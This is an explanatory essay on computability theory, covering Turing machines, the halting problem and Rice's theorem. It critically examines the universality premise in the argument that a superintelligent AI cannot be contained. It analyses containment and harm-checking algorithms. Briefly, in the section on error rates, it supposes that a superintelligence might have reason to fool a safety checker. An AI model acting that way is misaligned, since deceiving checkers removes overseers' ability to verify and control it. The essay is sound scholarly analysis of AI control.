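# Must a superintelligent agent be able to run any program? The universality premise in arguments that AI cannot be verified or contained

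## Universal machines and what cannot be decided about programs

The universality premise is the assumption that a superintelligent agent, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human, can run any program. Some arguments that nobody could verify or contain such an agent depend on this premise. The premise and the theorems these arguments combine it with come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems algorithms can and cannot solve. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person or machine could follow mechanically, without judgement or luck. The theory dates from the 1930s, before electronic computers existed, but its results about what algorithms cannot solve apply to every computer, however fast.

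### Turing machines and the universal machine

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, based it on a person calculating with a pencil on squared paper. The machine has an unlimited tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and is always in one of finitely many states. At each step it reads one square. A fixed table of rules then determines, from what it read and its current state, what to write on the square, which way to move and which state to enter next. The table is the program, and the tape serves as input, working memory and output.

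The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a small machine that adds two numbers. A row of n + 1 ones stands for the number n, so the sum 3 + 4 starts out as four ones, a zero and five ones. The machine erases the leftmost one, moves right until it reaches the zero, and changes the zero to a one. It then returns to the left end, erases another one, and stops, leaving eight ones, the code for 7. It has four states and a halting state. One of Turing's own examples also has four states but never stops, because it prints 0, skips a square, prints 1, skips a square, and starts over.

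The Turing machine model deliberately puts no limit on tape or time. If no Turing machine can do a task even with unlimited memory, then no real computer can do it, however large.

A table of rules is a finite text, so it can be written on a tape. Turing devised a code that turns any such table into a whole number. His machine for printing alternating 0s and 1s becomes a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. He then constructed a universal machine U, which takes a description of any program P and an input x, and reproduces what P does on x. In symbols, U(P, x) = P(x), and if P runs forever on x then so does U. U keeps on its tape the rules of P and a record of P's current situation (what is on P's tape, which square P is reading, and what state P is in). It finds the rule that fits the record, writes out the situation that results, and repeats. U's own rules are the same whether it is running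 the adding machine or a chess program.

A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine, and simulating one universal machine is enough. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete if one ignores the memory limits of the computers they run on.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that any function a mechanical procedure can compute, some Turing machine can compute too. Nobody can prove it, since it equates an informal idea with an exact definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for it is that several independent definitions of computability cover exactly the same functions, and that nobody has found a counterexample.

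### The halting problem

A family of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm, which always halts, answers every question in the family correctly, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. The best-known undecidable family is the halting problem: given a program and an input, does the program eventually stop on that input? Running the program can show that it stops, but can't show that it never will, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

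*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the proof in the form that most textbooks now use. Suppose there were a perfect checker, a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always halts, and correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever". Then anyone could write a program Q that takes p as input and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. A program can take its own text as input, just as a word-counting program can count the words in its own source code. If H answers "halts", Q goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", Q stops at once.

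When Q runs on its own text, it halts only if H outputs "runs forever", and it runs forever only if H outputs "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so there is no perfect checker.

For any proposed checker, the argument gives a program that the checker gets wrong or never answers. That program depends on the checker, and a different checker may handle it correctly. The argument does not imply that there is a particular program whose behaviour nobody can work out. For example, it is easy to see why the adding machine halts on every pair of numbers.

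Textbooks usually credit the result to Turing. Hamkins and Nenu think he deserves qualified credit, but they point out that his 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor this proof, and that he designed his machines to run forever. He proved that two other questions are undecidable, namely whether a machine prints infinitely many digits and whether it ever prints a given symbol. The self-referential argument about halting appeared in a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

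Davis's version of the problem, which matters for any argument about a single machine, fixes one machine Z and varies only what is on its tape at the start. For many machines, such as the adder, this problem is easy. But if Z is universal, it is exactly as hard as the general problem, because Z halts on the pair (P, x) if and only if P halts on x. A family of questions about one fixed machine can therefore be undecidable, provided that the questions range over infinitely many inputs.

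### Reductions and Rice's theorem

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction, which means showing that a solution to the new problem would also solve the old one. For example, no program can perfectly check whether other programs ever print the word "hello". Given any program P and input x, one can write a new program that runs P on x, discards anything P would have printed, and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" exactly when P halts on x, so a perfect "hello" checker would also be a perfect halting checker, which is impossible. The translation must turn every halting question into a case of the new problem. Turning the new problem into halting questions would not show that it is undecidable.

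This does not depend on the word "hello". Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a general theorem that covers many such questions. A semantic property is a property of what a program computes, so if two programs run forever on the same inputs and give the same outputs on all others, either both have the property or neither does. The property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not. Rice's theorem is that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property.

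An algorithm can easily check some properties of a program's code. The Open Logic Project's *Rice's Theorem*, part of a free logic textbook, gives as examples whether a program has more than 150 symbols, has more than 22 lines, or contains a "while" statement. Whether the program halts on input 0, or ever outputs an even number, is semantic and therefore undecidable. Some questions about how a program runs are also decidable. Running a program on input 0 for 1,000 steps shows whether it halts within that many steps. Rice's theorem does not apply to this question because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same thing.

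People sometimes omit the word "semantic" when they restate Rice's theorem. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which applies computability theory to AI, states the theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. Read literally, that is false, because having more than ten states is a non-trivial property, and we can decide it by counting the states.

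The proof generalizes the "hello" reduction. Consider a non-trivial semantic property, and suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks it. (If such a program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Since the property is non-trivial, some program G has it. Given P and x, we can write a program that, on any input y, first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then runs G on y. If P halts on x, the new program computes the same function as G, so it has the property. If P does not halt on x, the new program runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decides the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

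Rice said he had excluded only a general method, one that works for all programs, and added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### Undecidable, unprovable and intractable

Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. A single yes-or-no question can't be undecidable in this sense, as Poonen (2012) explains in *Undecidable problems*, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. The same is true of any finite list of questions. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, notes that a list of ν questions has 2^ν possible answer sheets, one of which is correct, and that a program can print any one of them.

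Unprovability, by contrast, is about one statement and one set of axioms. The statement is unprovable from the axioms if no proof of it exists, and independent of them if no disproof exists either. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, which holds that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms of mathematics, ZFC, neither prove nor refute it if they are consistent. Confusingly, logicians also call such statements "undecidable".

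Undecidability and independence are connected. Poonen shows that if a family of questions is undecidable, infinitely many of them are independent of any axiom system that proves only correct answers about the family and whose axioms a program can list. If only finitely many were independent, a program could decide the family by storing the answers to those and, for any other question, generating theorems until the answer appeared.

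The converse does not hold, because a decidable problem can still have true instances that cannot be proved. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, gives an example from quantum physics. Identical particles sit on a square grid, and each interacts with its neighbours. The grid is frustration-free if some joint state gives every neighbouring pair its lowest energy at once, and the problem is to determine whether this holds for grids of every size. It is decidable for particles with a fixed number of basic states, d, because there is a cutoff size L(d) such that if the grid is frustration-free at that size, it is frustration-free at all sizes. Yet Shiraishi also constructs a specific set of interactions that, if ZFC is consistent, is frustration-free but cannot be proved so in ZFC. The two results are compatible because no algorithm can compute the cutoff from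 d. A correct procedure exists for each d, but for some values of d, ZFC cannot prove of any particular number that it is large enough. Decidability guarantees only that a correct algorithm exists, and we may not be able to find it or know that it is correct.

Intractable problems are decidable, but every known way of solving them takes far too long. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neural network that reads inputs of a fixed length, L bits, and performs a fixed amount of calculation on each. Trying all 2^L inputs will always show whether the network ever gives an output that some test rejects, but this becomes impractical as L grows. At L = 300, less than 40 letters of plain text, there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

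Strictly speaking, all questions about halting on real computers are of this kind. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so without new input it must either halt or return to an earlier state and then loop forever. In theory, one could wait to see which happens. Melo and colleagues raise this objection to their own use of Turing machines, and reply that examining a finite computer this way takes a much larger computer, which would itself need an even larger one to examine it. That is a sound practical point about the computing resources required, but it does not make the original question undecidable.

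### Total programs

A total program halts on every input. A program that doubles whatever number it receives is total. A program that counts up from zero until it finds a number whose square equals its input is not total, because it halts on 9 but runs forever on 10. Totality is a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is total, though the answer may be obvious for a particular program.

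A program known to be total halts on every input, but other questions about such programs can still be undecidable. Given any program P and input x, we can write a second program that takes a number n, runs P on x for n steps, and outputs 1 if P has halted by then and 0 if it has not. The second program is total because it always stops after simulating n steps. But it outputs 1 for some n exactly when P halts on x, so an algorithm that could decide whether such programs ever output 1 would solve the halting problem. Rice proved more generally in his 1953 paper that, even among total programs, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the set of values a program outputs.

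Alfonseca and colleagues applied these ideas to the question of whether anyone could determine, before letting a superintelligent machine act, that it will not harm humans. They concluded that no algorithm can do this in general. To extend the result from arbitrary programs to superintelligent machines, they assumed that such a machine can simulate a universal machine.

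## The premise as it appears in the containment argument

Alfonseca and colleagues posted their argument as a preprint in 2016 and published an expanded version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021. Both versions combine a theorem about programs in general with an assumption about superintelligent machines to conclude, as a corollary, that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence. The universality premise is part of both the assumption and their definition of a superintelligent machine.

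### What "superintelligent" and "containable" mean here

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a programmable machine with a program R. The machine receives the state of the world as an input D and acts on the world as a function of the output, R(D). They add that R must be able to simulate a universal machine.

This definition does not mention intelligence. Elsewhere the paper quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a superintelligence as an entity smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, but the formal definition has no such requirement. Memory limits aside, an office computer that reads data from the internet and controls the heating would come close to meeting the definition. So a result about "superintelligent machines" in the formal sense covers the agents Bostrom worries about only if those agents are universal.

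A superintelligent machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Because of the second requirement, switching the machine off permanently would not count as containment, even though it would prevent all harm. Neither would a cautious strategy that sometimes blocked harmless actions.

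"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" divides the containment problem into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D harms humans and FALSE otherwise. Computing it for every program and every input is the harm problem (the paper's term is "harming problem"). Control(R, D) calls Harm, then disables R if the result is TRUE and lets it run if the result is FALSE. Harm must never be wrong, which is stricter than the definition of "containable", because "reason to predict" harm could just mean good evidence.

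"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" sets aside the difficulty of defining harm. It assumes that someone has already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language, and examines whether containment would then be possible. It also states that any solution to the harm problem must simulate R on D in isolation, since the check itself must not hurt anyone. That doesn't follow, because a checker could study R's code without running it, which is how we can tell that the adding machine always halts. But the proof doesn't depend on this remark, because it rules out every algorithm for Harm, however it works.

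### HaltHarm and Theorem 1

Theorem 1 is that the harm problem is undecidable. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, whose input is a pair (T, I), where T is a Turing machine and I is an input for it. HaltHarm has two lines:

1. Execute T(I).
2. Execute HarmHumans().

HarmHumans is a program that harms humans in a finite time. HaltHarm reaches line 2 only if line 1 finishes. The containment argument treats line 1 as harmless in itself, because a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T halts on I.

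For example, let T be the earlier program that searches for a whole-number square root of its input. On input 9, T stops at 3, and HaltHarm then harms people. On input 10, T counts forever, so HaltHarm never reaches line 2 and harms no one.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the harm problem is decidable, so that some algorithm always halts and computes Harm(R, D) correctly for every program R and input D.
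2. Then the algorithm also works when R is HaltHarm and D is the pair (T, I), whatever T and I are.
3. In that case it returns TRUE if and only if HaltHarm harms humans on (T, I).
4. HaltHarm harms humans on (T, I) if and only if T halts on I.
5. So anyone could find out whether T halts on I by computing Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)). That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such algorithm.

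The proof is sound, and it doesn't require anyone to run HaltHarm. It is the same reduction as the "hello" one, with harming humans in place of printing a word. Its only assumptions about harm are that some program can cause it and that running T does not.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on gatekeepers for AI agents, uses the same construction to get a stronger result. It builds plans of the form "first solve this puzzle, then ...", so the right verdict on a plan depends on whether the puzzle has a solution. A category of plans is confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every plan in the category and never for any other, though it may run forever on the others. Halting is confirmable, but never halting is not. HaltHarm is safe on (T, I) exactly when T never halts on I, so no procedure can confirm all the safe cases and no others, even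 if it is allowed to give no answer on the unsafe ones.

Theorem 1 does not use the universality premise. HaltHarm must run any T it receives, so it contains a universal machine, but only because it was written that way. The proof assumes nothing about superintelligent agents and would be valid even if nobody ever built one. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is otherwise sympathetic to the view that powerful AI cannot be contained, notes that the result is proved "but only for arbitrary programs".

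Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, criticises a different part of the paper, its application of Rice's theorem to the property of harming humans. On Fox's definition, a contained machine must never output dangerous information or expose it while computing. Two programs can compute the same function even though only one of them is contained. The other might write a secret on its tape and erase it before answering, so that anyone watching its memory could read it. Containment in this sense is not a semantic property, so Rice's theorem does not show that it is undecidable, although Fox expects that it is.

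I don't think this damages Theorem 1, whose proof goes straight from the halting problem to the harm problem without using Rice's theorem.

Fox's example matters for only one step of that proof, the claim that running T is harmless. That claim would fail if T happened to write something dangerous where people could read it.

### From arbitrary programs to superintelligent machines

After proving Theorem 1, Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that containment is incomputable. To get there they add Assumption 2, which has three parts:

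- R must be able to simulate a universal machine.
- D includes every input that a universal machine can execute.
- The language of R has at least one operation, HarmHumans, that harms humans and takes a finite time.

A reduction here must turn every pair (T, I) into a question about what a superintelligent machine will do, which requires all three parts of the assumption. A machine that could only add numbers could not run T. A machine that could run T but only received temperature readings would never get T as input. If a machine had no way of harming anyone, it would be safe whether or not T halted.

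Corollary 3 states that the containment problem is incomputable. The 2021 version explains that this means "no single algorithm" can solve an arbitrary instance of it. Without Assumption 2, the argument would still show that containing programs in general is incomputable, because a Control function that was right about every program would solve the harm problem. But it would show nothing about superintelligence, because Theorem 1 leaves open the possibility that every superintelligent agent anyone builds will belong to a class of programs that are easy to check.

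The assumption is loosely worded. "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" takes it to mean that a superintelligent machine is "a (possibly identical) super-set of the Turing machines", and the abstract describes a program that "includes" all the programs a universal machine can execute. It is unclear how one machine can be a superset of machines, and simulating a program is not obviously the same as including it. The assumption also doesn't state that R carries out HarmHumans when T halts, though HaltHarm works only if R does.

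### The authors' reasons for the assumption

Alfonseca and colleagues introduce the assumption by saying that R and D are "arbitrarily complex", and describe it as in line with Bostrom's notion of superintelligence. They then cite Turing's 1948 comment that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who is subject to strict discipline is "in effect a universal machine". They don't state the inference, but presumably it is that if a person can carry out any program by hand, something much more intelligent can too.

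That is a reasonable argument that a superintelligent agent could run any program, but it tells us less about how the agent would behave. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, points out that people could in principle execute any program too. Yet we would hardly call them unpredictable in principle, it argues, because they have reasons for carrying out the programs they do.

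"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" gives its other reasons for the premise when it discusses formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. The paper accepts that verification works for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as those used in train scheduling, but argues that it is no use for containing a superintelligence. Programmers write such machines in Turing-complete languages, the machines have powerful sensors, and their input is the state of the world. The paper says this "seems unavoidable" if the machines are to help with society's hardest problems, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that these problems rule out the restrictions verification needs.

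The point about languages is weak because a Turing-complete language can express every program, including very simple ones, such as CSER's example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. The point about input supports the assumption better, since an agent that reads the internet could come across the text of almost any program. The assumption depends mostly on the claim about hard problems, which the paper asserts in a couple of sentences and CSER disputes.

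They also use an analogy to show how difficult checking would be in practice. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves as many non-blank symbols as any halting machine with the same number of states can. No algorithm can decide in general whether a machine is a busy beaver. The record for five states was set in 1989 by a machine that writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and when they wrote, there were about 40 other five-state machines that nobody had proved to run forever. They argue that if machines this small are so hard to analyse, a superintelligent machine with an arbitrarily large number of states must be harder.

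In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case by proving that no halting five-state machine runs for longer than the one found in 1989. This fits an observation added to the paper in 2021, that an undecidable question can still be settled for a given number of states, but the complexity of the algorithm must grow without limit as the number of states increases. The number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a long program can be easy to predict if its parts are simple.

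### What the authors concede

The 2021 version has a paragraph after Corollary 3 that is not in the preprint. In it, Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people make progress on other incomputable problems, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate solutions. They write that in practice, at best, we have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

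This is a large concession in a paper titled *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, since engineers accept small error rates in almost everything they build. How reassuring it is depends on what the error rate measures. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* is an example of research on approximate solutions to the halting problem. A program that has already run for a very long time will probably never halt, so a checker could wait for a while and then guess. Putting a number on "probably" requires choosing a probability distribution over running times, because there is no uniform distribution on the whole numbers. The resulting error rate is an average over many programs. A checker could be wrong about one program in a billion, and that one could be the superintelligence, especially if it had some reason to fool the checker.

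The second concession, which appears in both versions of the paper, is that we run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee that they are safe. The paper gives the example that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events that ends with the transmission of missile launch codes, yet people use their phones every day, confident "for all practical purposes" that nothing of the kind will happen. It says it is "not obvious" that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because machine learning makes a system's eventual behaviour harder to foresee. It adds that computability theory cannot answer this question. Its narrower claim is that the theory limits our ability to use one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk at all.

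### From the preprint to the press release

The abstracts of the 2016 preprint and the 2021 journal version differ in a couple of words. Alfonseca and colleagues first argued that "such containment" is impossible in principle, then changed the phrase to "total containment", which fits the journal version's new paragraph about error rates. Both abstracts also state that strict containment requires simulating a program that includes all others. They describe this as theoretically and practically "infeasible" in the preprint and "impossible" in the journal version, which makes the claim sound stronger. Read literally, the sentence is wrong in both versions, because a universal machine can simulate any other program. No algorithm can always determine whether the simulation will ever end.

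The publicity was less careful. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, where two of the authors, Cebrian and Rahwan, worked, issued a press release on 11 January 2021. The release, *Computer Scientists* (2021), said it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". Nearly the same text appeared in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* and in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from IMDEA Networks, the institute of another author, Fernández Anta. The release does describe the algorithm in question as one that prevents harm "under any circumstances", but it does not mention that the result assumes a superintelligence can simulate a universal machine, or that the authors allow for approximate checks with a small error rate.

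In the release, Rahwan explains the result by saying that a containment algorithm might inadvertently halt its own operations, and that nobody could then tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. This fairly describes what can go wrong with a checker that works by simulation, but Theorem 1 also covers checkers that never simulate anything.

Alfonseca's own summary was more modest. "It can be controlled in some cases, but not all," he told the technology site Synced for *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021). He added that if nobody ever builds human-level AI, the theorem will be just a theoretical exercise. He had been more pessimistic in an email to Motherboard, a technology site that covered the preprint, writing that he believed it would not be feasible to ensure a superintelligent AI never harmed humans. In the same coverage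 he described the method as reducing one problem to another and then applying what is known about the second to the first. That is backwards for an undecidability proof, which applies what is known about the first problem to the second, as the paper's proof correctly does.

CSER published its response in February 2021 because many popular summaries had presented the paper as showing that complex AI systems cannot be designed without unintended consequences. If that were true, CSER noted, there would be little point in funding formal verification or AI safety research. CSER credits the authors with seeing that a theorem about arbitrary programs does not by itself cover a particular AI, and says they use the universality premise to close this gap. CSER paraphrases the premise as saying that a superintelligent machine might execute arbitrary programs as subroutines "in an unpredictable manner".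 That is a stronger claim than Assumption 2, which requires only that R be able to simulate a universal machine.

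## What "can run any program" can mean

"This agent can run any program" could describe the language its programmers used, an ability it has, what it does whenever it meets a program, or how it decides what to do. These are four different claims about an agent A:

- A is written in a Turing-complete language. The language of A's code can express a universal machine.
- A is able to simulate any program. There is a fixed and simple way to code any program P and input x as an input for A so that, with enough memory, A arrives at P(x) if P halts on x and never arrives at a result if P runs forever.
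- A accepts any program as input. For every P and x, such an input can reach A in ordinary use, and when it does, A runs P on x for as long as P keeps going.
- A lets any program direct its actions. A runs whatever P and x it receives, and the outcome decides what it does in the world. For example, it opens a valve if P halts on x and leaves the valve shut if P runs forever.

An agent that lets any program direct its actions must accept any program as input, and an agent that accepts any program must be able to simulate any program. If such an agent has code, that code must be written in a Turing-complete language.

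None of these inferences works in reverse. A program that only adds numbers still only adds numbers when someone writes it in Python, a Turing-complete language. A universal machine that receives only temperature readings can simulate any program but does not accept programs as input. An agent could also recognise requests to run code and refuse them.

The gap between running a program and acting on the outcome is narrower. A machine might have two processors, one that runs any program it is sent and another that switches the street lights on at dusk. No program would then affect the lights. But if the machine had only one processor and had to finish the current program before doing anything else, the lights would come on only if the program halted. Programs can therefore determine what an agent does simply because the agent waits for them to finish, even if nobody intended this.

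### Why the encoding has to be simple

The definition of being able to simulate any program needs the words "fixed and simple". To use a machine M to simulate P, someone has to translate P and x into a starting situation for M, and then translate what M does back into an answer. If these translations can involve unlimited computing, M need not do any. *Small Universal Petri Nets with Inhibitor Arcs* (2013) notes that even a machine whose only instruction is "stop" would then count as universal.

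*On the Notion of Universality of Turing Machine* (Nozaki, 1969) gives an example of a machine with one state and two symbols. Its head moves right forever and changes nothing on the tape. Suppose the tape starts with a description of another machine and its starting configuration. After k steps the head has moved k squares, so an observer who sees the tape and the head's position can work out what the other machine would be doing after k steps. On the loosest definition, Nozaki's machine has simulated the other one, even though the observer did all the computation.

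Nozaki was comparing definitions because the pioneers of the subject had each used a different one without saying so. Claude Shannon, for instance, argued that no universal machine has only one state, but his implicit definition was so strict that it also excluded small machines that Marvin Minsky and Shigeru Watanabe had presented as universal.

By then Martin Davis had already proposed a definition that avoids most of the trouble. According to Calvert, Harizanov and colleagues, in *In Memory of Martin Davis*, Shannon and John McCarthy had asked for a definition of universal machines that addressed how simple the encoding is. Davis answered in 1956 and published a two-page paper on the definition the next year. Under his 1956 definition, a machine M is universal if the set of all starting situations from which it eventually halts is computably enumerable and complete.

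A set is computably enumerable if a program can list its members, perhaps without ever finishing. The pairs (P, x) for which P halts on x form such a set, because one can run all programs side by side and list each pair when its program stops. A computably enumerable set S is complete if every other computably enumerable set W reduces to it. That means there is an always-halting program θ such that, for every x,

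x is in W if and only if θ(x) is in S.

For the halting problem, the encoder θ turns each pair (P, x) into a starting situation from which M halts exactly when P halts on x. θ may do any amount of computing as long as it always finishes. An algorithm that always finishes can't solve the halting problem, and the decoder only checks whether M has stopped, so M must do the part of the work that such an algorithm can't. Nozaki's machine never halts and the machine that only stops always halts, so both fail the test. Davis proved that any machine that passes can simulate every Turing machine.

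Delvenne, Kürka and Blondel, in *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, show that the trouble can return when this approach is extended to systems with infinite starting configurations. Their example is a system that only moves along a tape. If the tape can start out holding the complete record of a universal machine's computation, moving along it is enough to determine whether that machine halts. They don't count this system as universal, because it "just reads the memory". To exclude such cases, they let the user specify only finitely many symbols at the start, and let only a device with a fixed, finite memory observe the result.

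The question caused a public argument in 2007, when Alex Smith won a prize for a proof that a certain Turing machine with two states and three symbols is universal. Smith's proof starts the machine on an infinite pattern that never repeats. In *Smallest universal machine*, Pratt (2007) understood the proof to argue that the machine must be universal because the machine and its encoder together are universal and the encoder alone is not. Pratt objected that this does not follow, since two machines can be universal together when neither is universal alone. For example, a pushdown automaton's only unlimited memory is a stack from which it can take only the top item, so it is not universal, but two of them together can simulate any Turing machine by using one stack for each half of the tape.

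Smith replied that it was reasonable to call the machine universal because the starting pattern was very simple to construct. There was some precedent for infinite patterns. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, use the term "weakly universal" for machines that need a fixed word repeated forever on both sides of the input. Pratt had proposed his own definition, but a day later, in *Simplest universal Turing machine*, he admitted that it had the same flaw he had found in Smith's proof. He repaired it by limiting the memory of whatever reads the result, so that the reader could not contribute to the computation it was judging.

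We can hold agents to a strict standard without excluding ordinary universal machines. *Some Considerations on Universality* (2009) points out that these machines need only very simple encoders and decoders, which take time proportional to the length of the text and use a fixed amount of memory. So saying that an agent can simulate any program should mean that someone can give it the program's text and input, translated symbol by symbol if necessary, and leave the rest to the agent. If a person has to work out each step and tell the agent what to do next, the person is running the program.

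### Five cases

The table applies the four claims to five cases. Like the theory itself, it ignores limits on memory and time.

| Case | Written in a Turing-complete language | Able to simulate any program | Accepts any program as input | Lets any program direct its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python program that prints one line and stops | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pocket calculator | Perhaps | No | No | No |
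| Clerk with pencil and paper | Does not apply | Yes | Only if the job requires it | Only under unusual orders |
| Web browser that runs scripts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for actions open to scripts |
| Agent with an interpreter that its code never calls | Yes | No | No | No |

CSER used the Python program as its example against the containment argument. The program ignores its input, so no encoding could make it simulate anything.

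The calculator is an ordinary one that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides. Its manufacturer may well have written its software in a Turing-complete language, but each key starts a fixed piece of arithmetic that soon ends. Someone could carry out a long program on it by reading each result and deciding which key to press next. The person and the calculator would then be a universal team in Pratt's sense, but the person would supply what the calculator lacks. A programmable calculator, which can store instructions and repeat them until some condition holds, belongs in the same category as the browser.

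A browser comes closest to what the containment argument needs. Web pages contain programs in JavaScript, a Turing-complete language, and a browser with scripts enabled runs them without first finding out what they will do. It may limit their running time by offering to stop a script that gets stuck in a loop. Scripts also control some of what the browser does, such as what it displays and what it sends over the network, but browsers normally prevent them from reading arbitrary files on the computer. Since a browser lets any program control only some of its actions, the claim that an agent can run any program needs to specify which of the agent's actions the program can control.

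The agent with the unused interpreter is plausible, because programmers often include large libraries of code and use only a small part of them. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, so this one is a universal machine. Suppose that nothing else in the agent can run programs and that no input ever leads to the interpreter. Then the agent contains a universal machine but is not able to simulate any program, since no input would make it do so. No general method can determine whether a program ever reaches a given part of its code, by the same reduction that showed this for printing "hello". For a particular agent it may be easy, for example if no instruction refers to the interpreter. If a security flaw lets an attacker start the interpreter, the claim that no input leads to it was false.

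### The clerk

Alfonseca and colleagues support their assumption with Turing's 1948 remark about a person working under strict discipline. Turing described the arrangement more fully in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A human computer (a person who did calculations for a living) follows rules from a book and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The employer changes the book for each new job, and the supply of paper is unlimited.

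A clerk with that equipment can simulate any program, since Turing modelled his machines on such a person. The simulation would take a very long time, but the usual idealisation is that the clerk never dies.

Strict discipline removes most of what makes the clerk a person, including the tendency to refuse tasks and make mistakes. Turing's 1950 paper includes a sample conversation with an unseen respondent, who might be a person or a machine imitating one. The respondent declines to write a sonnet, then takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

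Suppose an employer gives a real clerk the earlier program that looks for a whole-number square root, with 10 as the input. A clerk who followed the program exactly would count forever. A real clerk would notice that 3 × 3 is too small and 4 × 4 is too big, stop, and report that there is no answer. A less mathematical clerk would get bored or go home at the end of the day. So whether a real clerk is still working next week doesn't depend on whether the program halts.

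Suppose the employer had said, "Work through whatever book I give you, and if you ever reach the end, break the window," and the clerk obeyed without question and never gave up. The clerk would then break the window only if the program in the book halted, so predicting whether he would do so, for every possible book, would be as hard as the halting problem. This clerk accepts any program and lets it determine one of his actions. Turing's remark implies that a person could behave like this, but gives no reason to think that anybody does.

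People choose which rules to follow, and others predict what they will do from their desires, habits and job requirements. An accountant could, in principle, carry out any program by hand, but learning this doesn't make her colleagues less sure that she will come to work on Monday. CSER accepts that people are hard to predict, but says this is because nobody designed them to be predictable, and argues that engineers can make computer programs more predictable.

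A defender of the premise could reply that choosing is also computation. If an agent's choices come from a very complicated program, then saying that it chooses which rules to follow only shifts the problem to predicting those choices, and a superintelligent agent might choose for reasons no human could follow. That may well be right, and it could make the agent extremely hard to predict. But the difficulty would come from how the agent chooses, and its ability to follow any rule book wouldn't add to it. A proof of undecidability by the HaltHarm route would still have to show that the outcome of any program at all can determine what the agent chooses.

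People sometimes let a calculation decide for them. For example, a bank clerk may approve a loan whenever a formula gives a high enough score. But the bank deliberately picked a formula that finishes. The clerk lets one program direct an action, which is much less than letting every program do so.

### Which claim each statement of the premise makes

Alfonseca and colleagues word the premise differently in different parts of their paper. In the abstract, they assume that a superintelligence will "contain a program that includes all the programs" a universal machine can execute. When the preprint appeared in 2016, a reader on an internet forum asked what "includes" meant. It can't mean that the agent stores a copy of each program, because there are infinitely many. The reader found an answer after Assumption 2, where Alfonseca and colleagues explain that the machine could simulate any Turing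 machine on any input. On that reading, the abstract's premise is that the agent can simulate any program. But "contain" is weaker than "can simulate", because the agent with the unused interpreter also contains such a program.

The paper's definition of a superintelligent machine and the first part of Assumption 2 also require only that the agent be able to simulate any program. The odd remark that the agent is a "super-set" of the Turing machines requires the same, if it means that the agent can compute everything that any of them can. The second part of Assumption 2, about the range of inputs, partly supports the claim that the agent accepts any program as input. It lets every program reach the agent but leaves open whether the agent runs them. The paper's remark about programming languages makes only the weakest of the four claims, that the agent is written in a Turing-complete language.

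HaltHarm lets any program direct its actions, but the claim that a superintelligent agent does the same is not part of Assumption 2 or any of the paper's other statements of the premise.

In CSER's version of the premise, the machine might execute arbitrary programs as subroutines. This is closest to the claim that the agent accepts any program as input. CSER denies that claim in its main reply, which is that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. So CSER can agree that a superintelligent agent would be able to simulate any program, as it agrees that a person could, and still reject the conclusion.

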